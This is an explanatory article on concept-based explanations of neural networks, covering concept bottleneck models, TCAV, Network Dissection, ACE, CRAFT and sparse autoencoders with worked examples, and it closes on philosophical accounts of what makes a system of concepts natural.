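# What makes a set of concepts good for explaining an AI model

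## What is a concept-based explanation?

A concept-based explanation accounts for an AI model's output in terms of properties that people recognise, such as "striped chest" or "bone spur". Researchers developed these explanations mainly for neural networks, which turn pixels or words into long lists of internal numbers (activations) that a reader can't interpret. The more familiar kind of explanation is the heatmap, which colours the parts of an input that most influenced the output.

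A heatmap and a concept-based explanation can give quite different accounts of the same prediction. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) examines an image classifier that labelled a photograph "Northern Flicker", a North American woodpecker. The heatmap highlighted the bird's head, above all the black eye and the red stripe. It showed where the influential pixels were, but not whether the colour or the shape mattered, or how much the feathers counted. The heatmaps for other birds almost always highlighted the head or upper body too. For the same photograph, the concept-based method listed dots on the torso, a red spot and black eyes on the head, and longer dots and stripes on the wings. It also measured how much each concept contributed. The dotted texture contributed most, which a reader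 would have no reason to expect from a heatmap centred on the head. The researchers named the concepts from their own reading of sample images, so the list already contains some human interpretation.

Such lists are most useful when the model is wrong. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) includes a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a standard network labelled "shovel". The heatmap doesn't help explain the error. The CRAFT method found two influential concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants". Both are common in the network's training photographs of shovels, which often show people in winter clothes clearing their driveways. The training data probably included no pictures of astronauts' trousers.

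### What counts as a concept

Researchers don't agree on what counts as a concept. In work on images, the most common definition is a notion that ordinary language can describe, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear" (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024, *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*). The philosopher Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, similarly counts something as a *human* concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that test, the set of human concepts changes over time, and "smartphone" was not one a century ago.

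*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, and which may have no natural human description. Some properties fall between these concepts and the ones people can describe, because people can recognize them but not name them. In the user study in *FaCT* (2025), participants rated whether collections of images showed a single understandable concept, and were told that a concept can be visually clear even when it is hard to find a word for it.

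A second disagreement is over whether a concept belongs to the inputs or to the model. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function that assigns every possible input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Under this definition, "striped chest" exists whether or not any model has learned it. The software library *Interpreto* (2025) instead defines concepts as interpretable features that the model uses in its computation, so a property that the model ignores is not one of its concepts. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) loosely identifies a concept with a vector that represents the model's activations for relevant inputs. The difference matters in practice because, if concepts belong to the inputs, we can ask whether a model has learned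 "striped chest" and find that it hasn't.

To judge explanations, we can define a concept as a property or category that groups inputs and that a person can recognise and name, or learn to recognise. This definition follows Kůr and colleagues in defining concepts in terms of inputs, and it includes patterns that people can see but have no name for. It excludes any unit of information that no person could learn to spot, even if a network depends on it heavily.

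### A worked example: finch or wren

Take an invented classifier that sorts photographs into finches and wrens. A neural network looks for three concepts in each photograph and answers yes (1) or no (0) for each. A simple rule then adds up the answers:

score = 3 × (red crown) + 1 × (striped chest) − 1 × (curved beak)

If the score is 3 or more, the label is "finch"; otherwise it is "wren".

The network next receives a photograph of a finch with a red crown, a striped chest and a straight beak. The head is in shadow, so the network answers no for "red crown". The score is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the label is "wren". A birdwatcher reads the three answers, notices the mistake and changes "red crown" from no to yes. The rule now gives 3 + 1 − 0 = 4, and the label becomes "finch". Changing a concept's value by hand and letting the model recompute its prediction is called an intervention.

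| Photograph | Red crown | Striped chest | Curved beak | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finch, crown missed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | wren |
| Same finch, crown corrected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | finch |
| Same finch, only the beak misread | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | finch |
| Female finch with no red, all answers right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | wren |

Some mistakes matter more than others. If the network identifies the crown correctly and gets only the beak wrong, the score is 3 and the label stays the same.

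The same operation works on real models. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built a model that predicts ten clinical concepts from a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and uses them to grade arthritis severity from 0 to 3. Replacing two of the model's concept values with a radiologist's reduced its typical error (the root mean squared error) from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

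### Why a set of clear concepts can still fail

The last row of the table shows a different kind of failure. Many female finches have no red on the head. The network predicts all three concepts correctly for such a bird but still gives the wrong label. The birdwatcher has no concept prediction to correct, because the concept that would distinguish this bird from a wren isn't on the list.

So one has to judge the whole set of concepts used to explain a model, called the concept system, as well as the individual concepts. The most obvious defect in a concept system is a missing concept, and a single omission can make the remaining concepts useless. Yeh and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a model receives a row of independent coin flips and outputs whether the number of heads is odd. With one concept per coin, the concepts recover the model's output perfectly and score 1 on the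 paper's measure of completeness. If one coin is left out, completeness falls to 0, because the output can only be guessed from the remaining coins, however many there are. Few real tasks depend this heavily on every concept, but the example shows that a list with 99 of 100 relevant concepts isn't necessarily 99% as good as the full list.

Duplicate concepts cause a less visible problem. Suppose someone adds "red on top of the head" to the finch classifier as a fourth concept, and training splits the red crown's weight of 3 evenly between the two. Both concepts are clear, but the network misses both in the shaded photograph. A birdwatcher who corrects only "red crown" raises the score from 1 to 2.5, and the classifier still answers "wren". The birdwatcher would reasonably conclude that the crown hardly matters, even though it matters as much as before.

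A list can also contain concepts that are clear but useless. Researchers often ask a language model to write the concepts, and *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives examples from a set of bird photographs: "loud, rasping voice", "a Mohs hardness of 10", and "a trackpad or mouse". A photograph can't show a rasping voice, so a network that outputs a value for it must be getting that value from something else in the picture.

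Finally, a set can be too large. Large sets are hard for computers to analyse, and human readers reach their limit with far fewer concepts. Three yes-or-no concepts allow 8 combinations, while 112 allow more than 10³³. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest sets of concepts that suffice for a prediction. For some images that a classifier labelled "ship", "harbour" alone was enough. The number of steps needed to check whether a set suffices grows exponentially with the length of the concept list. To make the check feasible, the team has to assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the model away from its original answer.

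### Concepts built in, or found afterwards

The finch classifier is a concept bottleneck model (CBM), which first predicts concepts from the input and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues write this as f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into concept values and f turns those values into a label. Because f receives only the concept values, changing one directly affects the prediction. The drawback is that someone must choose the concepts before training and, in the original version, label the training examples with them.

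A post-hoc method looks for concepts in a model that was trained without them. For instance, it might test whether some direction in the activations separates striped birds from plain ones. These methods vary widely in how they search, and some need no concept labels. They are the only choice when nobody can retrain the model, and they leave its accuracy unchanged. However, *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing guarantees that the model uses the concepts at all.

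On Freiesleben's account, a part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active when the concept is present and if removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the prediction. Many post-hoc methods show only that the first condition holds. For example, a network may contain a reliable signal for "striped chest" that has no effect on how it classifies the bird.

Koh and colleagues took this as a strong reason to build the concepts in. In their bird experiments, simple classifiers that predicted the concepts from an ordinary network's activations were wrong about 9% of the time, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. They also objected that even accurate predictions give no way to change one concept inside the network and see the result. That objection has weakened since 2020. Canizales and colleagues test whether a network uses chosen concepts by erasing them from its activations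 and checking whether the label changes, though erasing one concept can also alter the strength of others.

For a known task with an established vocabulary, such as grading X-rays, building the concepts into the model seems better. This helps much less when the aim is to discover what a model has learned, because a fixed list cannot contain a concept that nobody thought of. Barez and colleagues make this point about safety work, where the concern is often an unknown failure.

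### One prediction, or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for a single prediction, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general, such as which concepts matter most for a class. Either kind of model can have both.

In the finch classifier, the weights are the global explanation: a red crown adds 3 to the "finch" score, a striped chest adds 1, and a curved beak subtracts 1. The local explanation of the corrected photograph is the sum 3 + 1 − 0, where the beak contributes nothing even though it has a weight in the model. Similarly, the red crown has the largest weight but adds nothing to the female finch's score.

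Achtibat and colleagues describe a network that estimates people's ages. For three different faces, the heatmaps all centred on the eyes, but the local concepts differed: large irises and round eyes for a child of three to seven; more visible white of the eye and clearer eyebrows for an adult of 25 to 32; and heavy wrinkles, tear sacs and a large nose for someone over 60. A global catalogue would include all of these concepts but wouldn't show which of them determined the estimate for a particular face.

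### The CUB birds dataset

Many experiments on concepts use Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The task is to name the species in each photograph. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the original annotations as covering 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colours and beak shapes, arranged into 28 groups. To study gaps in a set of concepts, researchers sometimes remove most of the attributes. A version called CUB-Incomplete keeps all 200 species but only 22 concepts from 7 groups.

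In the original data, a single crowdworker judged the attributes of each photograph. Koh and colleagues found these labels noisy and replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wings", every crow gets black wings. They also dropped the attributes that then applied to too few species, which left 112. Most later work on concept bottleneck models uses this processed version, so on CUB a concept label usually describes the species and not the individual photograph. (The knee X-rays, by contrast, have labels for each image.)

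CUB's concept labels are set by species, which affects how to read almost any result on the dataset. A crow with its wings out of the frame still has the label "black wings", and a model that recognises the species can match every concept label without examining the wings or beak. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the species labels with crowdworkers' labels for each image and found that they agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Agreement rose only to about 84% for the judgments the crowdworkers were surest of. Some of the disagreement is crowdworker error. Even so, the bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues match the species labels about 97% of the time, which is hard to achieve by reporting only what each photograph shows.

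## How do the main methods get their concepts?

Every concept-based method has to choose concepts and define what they mean, and it has to link each one to patterns in the data. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, calls the first task semantics and the second grounding. Methods that start with a list written by a person or a language model may include concepts that match nothing in the network. Other methods start by using an algorithm to search the network's activations, and they may find patterns that no existing word describes.

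### Matching units to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) asked whether single units in an image network respond to concepts that people have already labelled. A unit here is one channel of a layer, and it produces a coarse map of how strongly it responds at each place in the image. The labels come from Broden, a dataset that combines several image collections and covers objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Annotators had marked most of these pixel by pixel.

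The method runs every Broden image through the network and records the unit's activations. It sets a threshold that only the top 0.5% of those values exceed, enlarges each map to the size of the image, and marks the region above the threshold. It then compares the marked regions with the labelled ones across the whole dataset:

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of them)

IoU stands for "intersection over union". Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 1,500, and 500 of these overlap. Together they cover 2,000 pixels, so the score is 500 / 2,000 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and name it after its best-scoring concept. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass it by sharing about 8% of their area. However, other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking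 of the networks.

The researchers checked the names by asking people whether each one fitted the image patches that most activated its unit. In the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of names that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic names, compared with 82% of the human-written ones, partly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there. In any layer, a unit that responds to something that isn't in Broden scores badly, however clear the pattern is.

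A second experiment tested whether single units are the right place to look for concepts. The researchers randomly rotated the axes of a layer's activation space, which loses no information because the next layer can undo the rotation. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, so that network's original units matched human concepts far better than arbitrary directions did. But a concept can also be spread over many units, and Network Dissection would miss it.

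### A direction for each concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, dropped the assumption that a single unit represents each concept. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), also lets users define a concept with a few example images. Some experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine.

To test whether stripes matter for the label "zebra", an analyst collects striped pictures and random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to that boundary and points to the striped side.

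The next step is to find out whether moving in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra". For an input x with activations a(x), the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where h turns the layer's activations into the zebra score, and the gradient ∇h lists how much the score changes with each activation. For a layer with just two activations, let v be (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one photograph (2, −1). The sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the score. TCAV repeats this for every zebra image and reports a proportion:

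TCAV score = (zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (all zebra images)

If the sensitivity is positive for 80 out of 100 zebras, the score is 0.8. Only the sign counts, so 80 tiny effects give the same score as 80 large ones.

Even a meaningless set of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues retrain the vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This guards against noise, but a vector can pass the test and still track something other than the concept it is named after. The classifier learns whatever separates the examples from the random pictures. When the researchers used a vector built from pictures of CEOs to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because of the CEOs' suits. One remedy is to replace the random pictures with pictures of similar concepts, for example by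 training the classifier to separate striped textures from dotted and meshed ones.

### Three ways to train a bottleneck

Network Dissection and TCAV both examine a finished network. A concept bottleneck model also starts from a human vocabulary, but uses it in training. The recipe of Koh and colleagues is simple: take an ordinary network, resize one layer so that it has one neuron per concept, and train those neurons to match the concept labels. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train g, which predicts the concepts, and f, which predicts the label from them:

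- Independent training: g learns to predict the concepts from the input, and f learns to predict the label from the true concept values. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
- Sequential training: g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including its mistakes.
- Joint training: both learn together by minimising (label error) + λ × (concept error).

The number λ sets how much the concepts count in joint training. When λ is zero, the model is an ordinary network whose "concepts" have no particular meaning. As λ grows, the result approaches that of sequential training.

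On the CUB birds, the independent and sequential models misclassified about 24% of the photographs, the joint model 19.9%, and an ordinary network 17.5%. The joint model does better than the other two concept models because training can adjust the concept values to help with the label, which may also pull them away from their stated meaning. On the knee X-rays, none of the concept models was less accurate than the ordinary network, and the sequential and joint models were slightly more accurate. Independent training has a different weakness, which is that f learns from perfect concept labels but then has to work with noisy predictions (*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, 2025). Knab and colleagues find no dominant training scheme in the literature.

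Under all three schemes f sees only the concept values, but nothing guarantees that the neuron labelled "black wings" responds to black wings.

### What happens in an intervention

In the X-ray model, the radiologist's value replaces the model's, but the bird models need an extra step. In the sequential and joint versions, f receives a logit, a raw score that can be any positive or negative number and that a further function turns into a probability. No single logit means "yes", so Koh and colleagues took the logits that the model gave each concept on the training data and used the 95th percentile for "yes" and the 5th for "no". If the training logits for "red crown" mostly lay between −6 and 4, a correction to "yes" would set the value to about 4. The researchers also corrected related concepts together, since a person who can see the wing knows its colour and needn't answer separate questions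 about red, black and brown. They corrected only concepts for parts of the bird that were visible in the photograph.

The model that performs best on its own doesn't necessarily perform best when someone corrects its concepts. On the X-rays, the independent model was slightly worse than the others without interventions, but it had the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected, because f had learned from true values. A joint model trained with very little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01) got slightly worse when it received the true values. For the birds, feeding f probabilities instead of logits made interventions simpler and more effective, but raised the error without interventions from 19.9% to 22.4%.

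An intervention changes a value in the model and doesn't show what causes what in the world. Koh and colleagues imagine that swelling predicts arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for "swelling" could make its arthritis grade more accurate, even though inducing swelling in the patient wouldn't change the disease.

### Hard and soft concepts

Suppose the finch classifier from the earlier example gives a probability of 60% that the crown is red, and 100% that the chest is striped and the beak straight. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes several ways the classifier can pass this information on.

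A soft concept keeps the score of 0.6, so the total is 3 × 0.6 + 1 = 2.8. That is below the threshold of 3, so the label is "wren". A hard concept rounds the score to yes or no. Here 0.6 rounds to yes, so the total is 3 × 1 + 1 = 4 and the label is "finch". A third option treats the score as a probability, draws many sets of yes-or-no answers and averages the results. About 60% of the draws give "finch".

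Hard values are easier to read and correct, but they usually make the model less accurate. They also allow less leakage, which happens when a concept's value carries information about the label beyond the concept's stated meaning. Knab and colleagues report that most published models use continuous scores. Some models represent each concept as a probability distribution, and others use a vector.

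In all of these formats, a zero is ambiguous. According to Knab and colleagues, it can mean that there is little evidence for the concept, that there is evidence against it, or that nobody can tell. The finch whose head was in shadow is an example of the last, because the classifier recorded "no red crown" when the crown wasn't visible.

### Letting a language model write the list

Labelling every training image with every concept by hand is slow and expensive. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses existing AI models instead. The language model GPT-3 writes the list of concepts, and CLIP links them to the images. CLIP turns images and text into vectors in a shared space, where an image lies close to text that describes it.

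The first step is to ask GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. The combined list is noisy, so filters remove phrases longer than 30 characters, near-copies of the class names, near-duplicates of other concepts, and concepts that CLIP hardly detects in the training images.

CLIP then scores every training image against every remaining concept. The researchers add a linear layer, with one output per concept, to the network they want to make interpretable (the backbone). They train this layer so that each output rises and falls with CLIP's scores for its concept, and they drop any concept whose output still matches poorly. Finally, they train a linear classifier to predict the class from the concept outputs, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, leaving 25 to 35 non-zero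 weights per class.

This did not require anyone to label concepts. For ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, it produced 4,505 concepts and an accuracy of 72.0%, compared with 76.1% for the original network. For CUB, it produced 211 concepts and an accuracy of 74.3%, compared with 76.7%.

The method has changed little since then. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) uses GPT-4, two of the same three prompts and most of the same filters, but makes one list of concepts for individual classes and another for broader groups of classes. Other versions change how the concepts are linked to the images. In one, an object detector searches the images for the concepts the language model listed.

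These methods guarantee a readable list of concepts, but not that the concepts contribute to the classification. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) explains why. In the label-free design, the concept layer multiplies the backbone's activations a by a matrix W₁, and the classifier multiplies the result by a matrix W₂. Since the product W₂W₁ is itself a single matrix, the two layers together are just a linear classifier on the original activations. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, or with terms from Roman law, linear models of this type still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a 100-class version of ImageNet. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the concepts are relevant. To address this, Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step to the part that predicts the concepts, so that the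 whole model no longer reduces to one linear classifier.

### Clustering pieces of images

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) objected that TCAV can only test concepts a user already has in mind. Their alternative, ACE, needs only a trained classifier and some images of one class (50 were enough for the ImageNet classes they tried).

ACE cuts each image into pieces at three levels of detail, from patches of texture to whole objects. It enlarges each piece to the size the network expects and records the activations. The k-means clustering algorithm then groups pieces with similar activations, and ACE discards pieces far from the centre of their group. Each remaining group counts as a concept, and TCAV measures its importance for the class.

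The players' jerseys were the most important concept for "basketball", ahead of the ball. The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked. Someone listing concepts for basketball might well have left jerseys out.

The groups looked coherent to people. When 30 participants had to pick the odd one out of six images, they were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with concepts that humans had labelled. Participants agreed less on what to call the concepts. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked them to describe a concept in one word, on average only 56% chose the most common word or a synonym.

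ACE also puts each piece in exactly one group, so a patch of red, striped feathers can count as "red" or "striped", but not both.

### Breaking activations into parts

Matrix factorisation removes that restriction. Fel and colleagues use it in CRAFT, the method that found "dirt" and "ski pants" in the photograph of the astronaut. CRAFT takes images that the network has assigned to a class, whether rightly or wrongly, because keeping only the correct ones would hide the network's errors. It cuts out random crops and stacks their activations into a matrix A, with one row per crop. It then looks for two smaller matrices that reproduce A as closely as possible:

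minimise ‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative numbers in U or W

Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how much of each concept one crop contains. Suppose a crop has the activations (3, 2, 4), and the two concept vectors are (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2). The crop is then one part of the first concept and two parts of the second, since 1 × (1, 2, 0) + 2 × (1, 0, 2) = (3, 2, 4). Without negative numbers, concepts can't cancel each other out, so they tend to look like parts of a picture.

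Some concepts are still hard to interpret because the last layers of a classifier merge different patterns that belong to the same class. For such a concept, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeats the factorisation on an earlier layer, where the patterns are still separate. CRAFT ranks the concepts by varying their amounts and measuring how much of the variation in the class score each one accounts for (its Sobol index).

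ACE and CRAFT have more in common than their procedures suggest. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance*, show that both approximate the activations as amounts of concepts multiplied by concept vectors, and differ only in the rules they impose. The team compared three sets of rules on the last layer of several networks. These are the results for ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and lower is better in both columns:

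| Method | Rule | Reconstruction error | Instability across subsets of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means (as in ACE) | One concept per input | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Principal component analysis | Concept vectors at right angles | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Non-negative factorisation (as in CRAFT) | No negative numbers | 0.57 | 0.14 |

Principal component analysis reproduces the activations best, but its concepts change a lot from one subset of the images to another. It also captures what varies, so it could miss the head in a set of dog photographs if every photograph shows one. Non-negative factorisation is nearly as accurate and much more stable, which makes it the best compromise of the three. Even "discovered" concepts depend partly on a human choice, though, because the researcher picks the rule before seeing any concepts, and a different rule would have produced different ones.

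### Sparse autoencoders

ACE and CRAFT usually extract a short list of concepts for one class at a time. A sparse autoencoder learns a much larger dictionary from activations across a whole dataset. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, possibly because networks store more features than they have neurons, so researchers use the dictionary's entries as concepts instead.

An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input. In the version that De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, take from earlier work on language models, the input is a vector of activations a:

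h = ReLU(W_E(a − b))

â = W_D h + b

The first line turns the activations into feature strengths h, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second line rebuilds the activations from those features. W_E, W_D and b are learned, and each column of W_D is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training minimises

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features in proportion to their strength, so that only a few are active for any input. Suppose there are two ways to rebuild the same activations. One uses two features with a total strength of 3 and leaves an error of 0.4, while the other uses ten features with a total strength of 9 and leaves an error of 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 1.0, so training favors the two-feature version. With λ = 0.01, they are 0.43 and 0.19, so it favors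 the ten-feature version. The researcher's choice of λ therefore helps determine what counts as a feature.

The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder has no term for whether people can understand its features. Features often match human concepts, but sparsity alone doesn't ensure it. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, add that many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well, so a low loss isn't enough to identify the meaningful one. As a partial check, they suggest comparing the dictionary with a concept bottleneck model, which uses labelled concepts. If a few of the autoencoder's directions, added in positive amounts, can rebuild the bottleneck's direction for "striped chest", the dictionary has captured something people recognise. If nothing in the dictionary resembles any labelled concept,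 there is reason to distrust all of it. The labelled concepts have their own biases and gaps, so they are only a reference point.

### Naming the features afterwards

A sparse autoencoder produces numbered features that still need names. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) names them automatically for CLIP, which represents images and text in the same vector space. It trains the autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors, then names each feature after the word whose vector is closest to the feature's direction, choosing from the 20,000 most frequent English words. A linear classifier predicts labels from the named features, which completes the concept bottleneck model. The same features can be used for several datasets. In one example, the features "colorful", "spheres" and "fence" together lead to the label "ball pit".

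Naming a feature after the closest word in a vocabulary always produces a name, even when no word is close. Rao and colleagues found that names fitted less well when the feature's direction lay further from its word, and in their user study the images that activated such features also looked less alike. A larger vocabulary would give some of these features better names, but others may not correspond to anything people would recognise.

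*Concepts from Representations* (2026) replaces the dictionary lookup with a multimodal language model, which summarises the images that most activate a feature. A language model then rates the concepts, with instructions to give high scores only to those that are visible, help tell classes apart and aren't shortcuts such as the background. That makes sense for building a better classifier, but it's less suitable for examining the original model, because an examiner would want to know whether it relies on backgrounds.

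### Building a bottleneck from a model's own features

The shortcut through CLIP's shared space works only for CLIP. De Santis and colleagues extend the idea to any image classifier. They train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activations and remove features that are almost never active. For each remaining feature, they show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't, including some chosen to look similar to the first ten, and have it propose a name. They then merge features with nearly identical names.

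The team then had GPT-4.1 look at up to 1,000 images per concept and mark whether the named concept was present. Rao and colleagues use the autoencoder's features directly, but the team chose not to because, in its words, "a concept name is only a hypothesis". It trained a new concept layer on the marks, and a linear classifier predicts the class from that layer's output. For CUB, this produced 278 concepts, and the naming and marking cost roughly $45.

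The resulting models are accurate even with short explanations. When the CUB model was restricted so that about five concepts, on average, accounted for 95% of a class's score, its accuracy was 73.7%, compared with 76.7% for the original network. Under the same restriction, the accuracy of the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues fell to 58.1%. Concepts that come from the network itself seem to capture more of the information needed for the task than concepts a language model guesses from the class names.

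However, the relabelling makes the concept layer follow GPT-4.1's reading of the name, so the layer may no longer track the feature that suggested the name. Some of those readings are doubtful. On a set of skin-lesion photographs, a few concepts described skin tone, probably because the highlighting meant to show GPT-4.1 where to look had altered the picture. The finished bottleneck is also a new model that approximates the old one, so its explanations apply primarily to itself. The step from image to concept value is still a black box, so De Santis and colleagues have no systematic way to check whether the new layer has learned a concept or something that tends to appear with it.

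## What makes a system of concepts natural for people to use?

An algorithm can sort the same inputs into groups in countless ways, and people would find most of those groups absurd. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in 1954. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after that date will be blue, which nobody expects.

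Goodman pointed out that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the starting vocabulary. If we start with "green" and "blue", the definition of "grue" needs a date. But if a language starts with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, green otherwise), its speakers need the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen". Logic alone gives no reason to prefer one vocabulary to the other.

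In *What Are Natural Concepts?*, Douven and Gärdenfors call a concept natural if it plays a part in human thinking, or plausibly could. They look for what makes concepts natural in people's judgments of similarity and the limits of their memory. In their view, natural concepts are the ones that belong to a well-designed system, so nobody can judge whether "green" is natural without looking at the other colour concepts.

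### Concepts as regions of a space

The account uses Gärdenfors's framework of conceptual spaces, which are geometric spaces where distance represents dissimilarity and each concept is a region. Colour space, for example, has three dimensions: brightness, hue (which forms a circle) and saturation (intensity). To build a conceptual space, researchers usually ask people how similar pairs of items are, then use a statistical technique to place the items so that the distances match the answers. They aim for few dimensions, each with a recognisable meaning. The weight of each dimension can change with the context, so an avocado can be a fruit in biology and a vegetable in the kitchen.

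Gärdenfors first proposed that natural concepts are convex regions. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. So if two shades are both red, every shade between them is red too. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025) explain in *Conceptual spaces* that "grue", which means green before a chosen date and blue after it, is not convex. In a space that combines colour with time, its region splits at that date into a green part and a blue part.

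Convex regions are easier to learn and remember than irregular ones. Someone who knows that a few shades are red can conclude that everything between them is red as well. Studies of colour naming support the idea, and Douven found the same pattern for "bowl" and "vase" in a space of vessel shapes. (Researchers have also looked for convex regions in the activations of neural networks.)

But convexity admits far too many concepts. If someone divided colour space with random flat cuts, every piece would be convex, though hardly any would match a colour people find useful.

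Prototypes narrow the choice somewhat. A prototype is the most typical member of a category, and people can assign every other item to the category with the nearest prototype, which divides the items into regions called Voronoi cells. For example, on a scale of greys from 0 (black) to 100 (white), "dark" might have its prototype at 20 and "light" at 80. The boundary is then at 50, so a grey of 45 is dark. A person only has to remember two numbers to classify the whole scale. If someone adds "medium" with a prototype at 50, the boundaries become 35 and 65, and the grey of 45 becomes medium. "Dark" now covers less even though its prototype hasn't moved, which is one reason to judge concepts as a system.

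With ordinary straight-line distance, Voronoi cells are always convex, but they can still make a poor system, for instance if most of the prototypes crowd into one corner of the space. Defining categories by their prototypes is also circular, because a prototype is the best example of a category, so identifying one requires already having the category. Averaging known examples doesn't solve this, since someone must first say which examples belong together. Later research rejected an early suggestion that the brain has built-in prototypes for the basic colours.

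### Five design criteria

Douven and Gärdenfors therefore treat the choice of concepts as an engineering problem. Imagine designing a creature that must compete for scarce resources in an unknown world. It has to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, but it has limited memory and can't detect very small differences. It must also learn quickly and communicate with others. These demands lead to five criteria:

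- Parsimony: the concepts shouldn't overload the creature's memory.
- Informativeness: together, the concepts should cover the domain well and roughly evenly, so that they help with choosing what to do. Someone who needs a car for rough mountain roads gains nothing from sorting cars by colour.
- Representation: each concept should have a prototype that represents all of its members well. This makes the concept easier to remember and reduces mistakes.
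- Contrast: the prototypes of different concepts should be easy to tell apart, because otherwise people will confuse them.
- Learnability: a learner should be able to acquire the concepts, ideally from a few examples. No designer can supply in advance every concept that a changing environment will require.

Parsimony and informativeness conflict, because every extra concept allows finer distinctions but takes up memory. Douven and Gärdenfors resolve this by considering what people need to do. Anyone who makes elderflower cordial has to distinguish black elder from red elder, but only a carpenter is likely to need separate concepts for ball-peen, tack and drywall hammers. So the right number of concepts depends on who will use them, and experts can reasonably have a finer system than beginners.

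Representation can also conflict with contrast. Suppose "dark" covers greys from 0 to 50 and "light" covers greys from 50 to 100. The most representative prototypes are the midpoints, 25 and 75. No grey is more than 25 steps from its prototype, but the two prototypes are only 50 steps apart. If the prototypes are pure black and pure white instead, they are 100 steps apart, but the middle greys are 50 steps from their prototypes. People seem to favour contrast for colours, since the shades they pick as typical tend to lie near the surface of colour space, where colours are most vivid.

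Liljencrants and Lindblom had already used the idea of contrast in 1972 to study why languages use so few of the vowels that the human voice can produce. They modeled vowels as electrically charged particles that repel each other in a container, and calculated the best positions for sets of 3 to 12 vowels. The results closely matched real languages for sets of 3 to 6 vowels. The predictions for larger sets had more errors, probably because vowels also have to be easy to pronounce.

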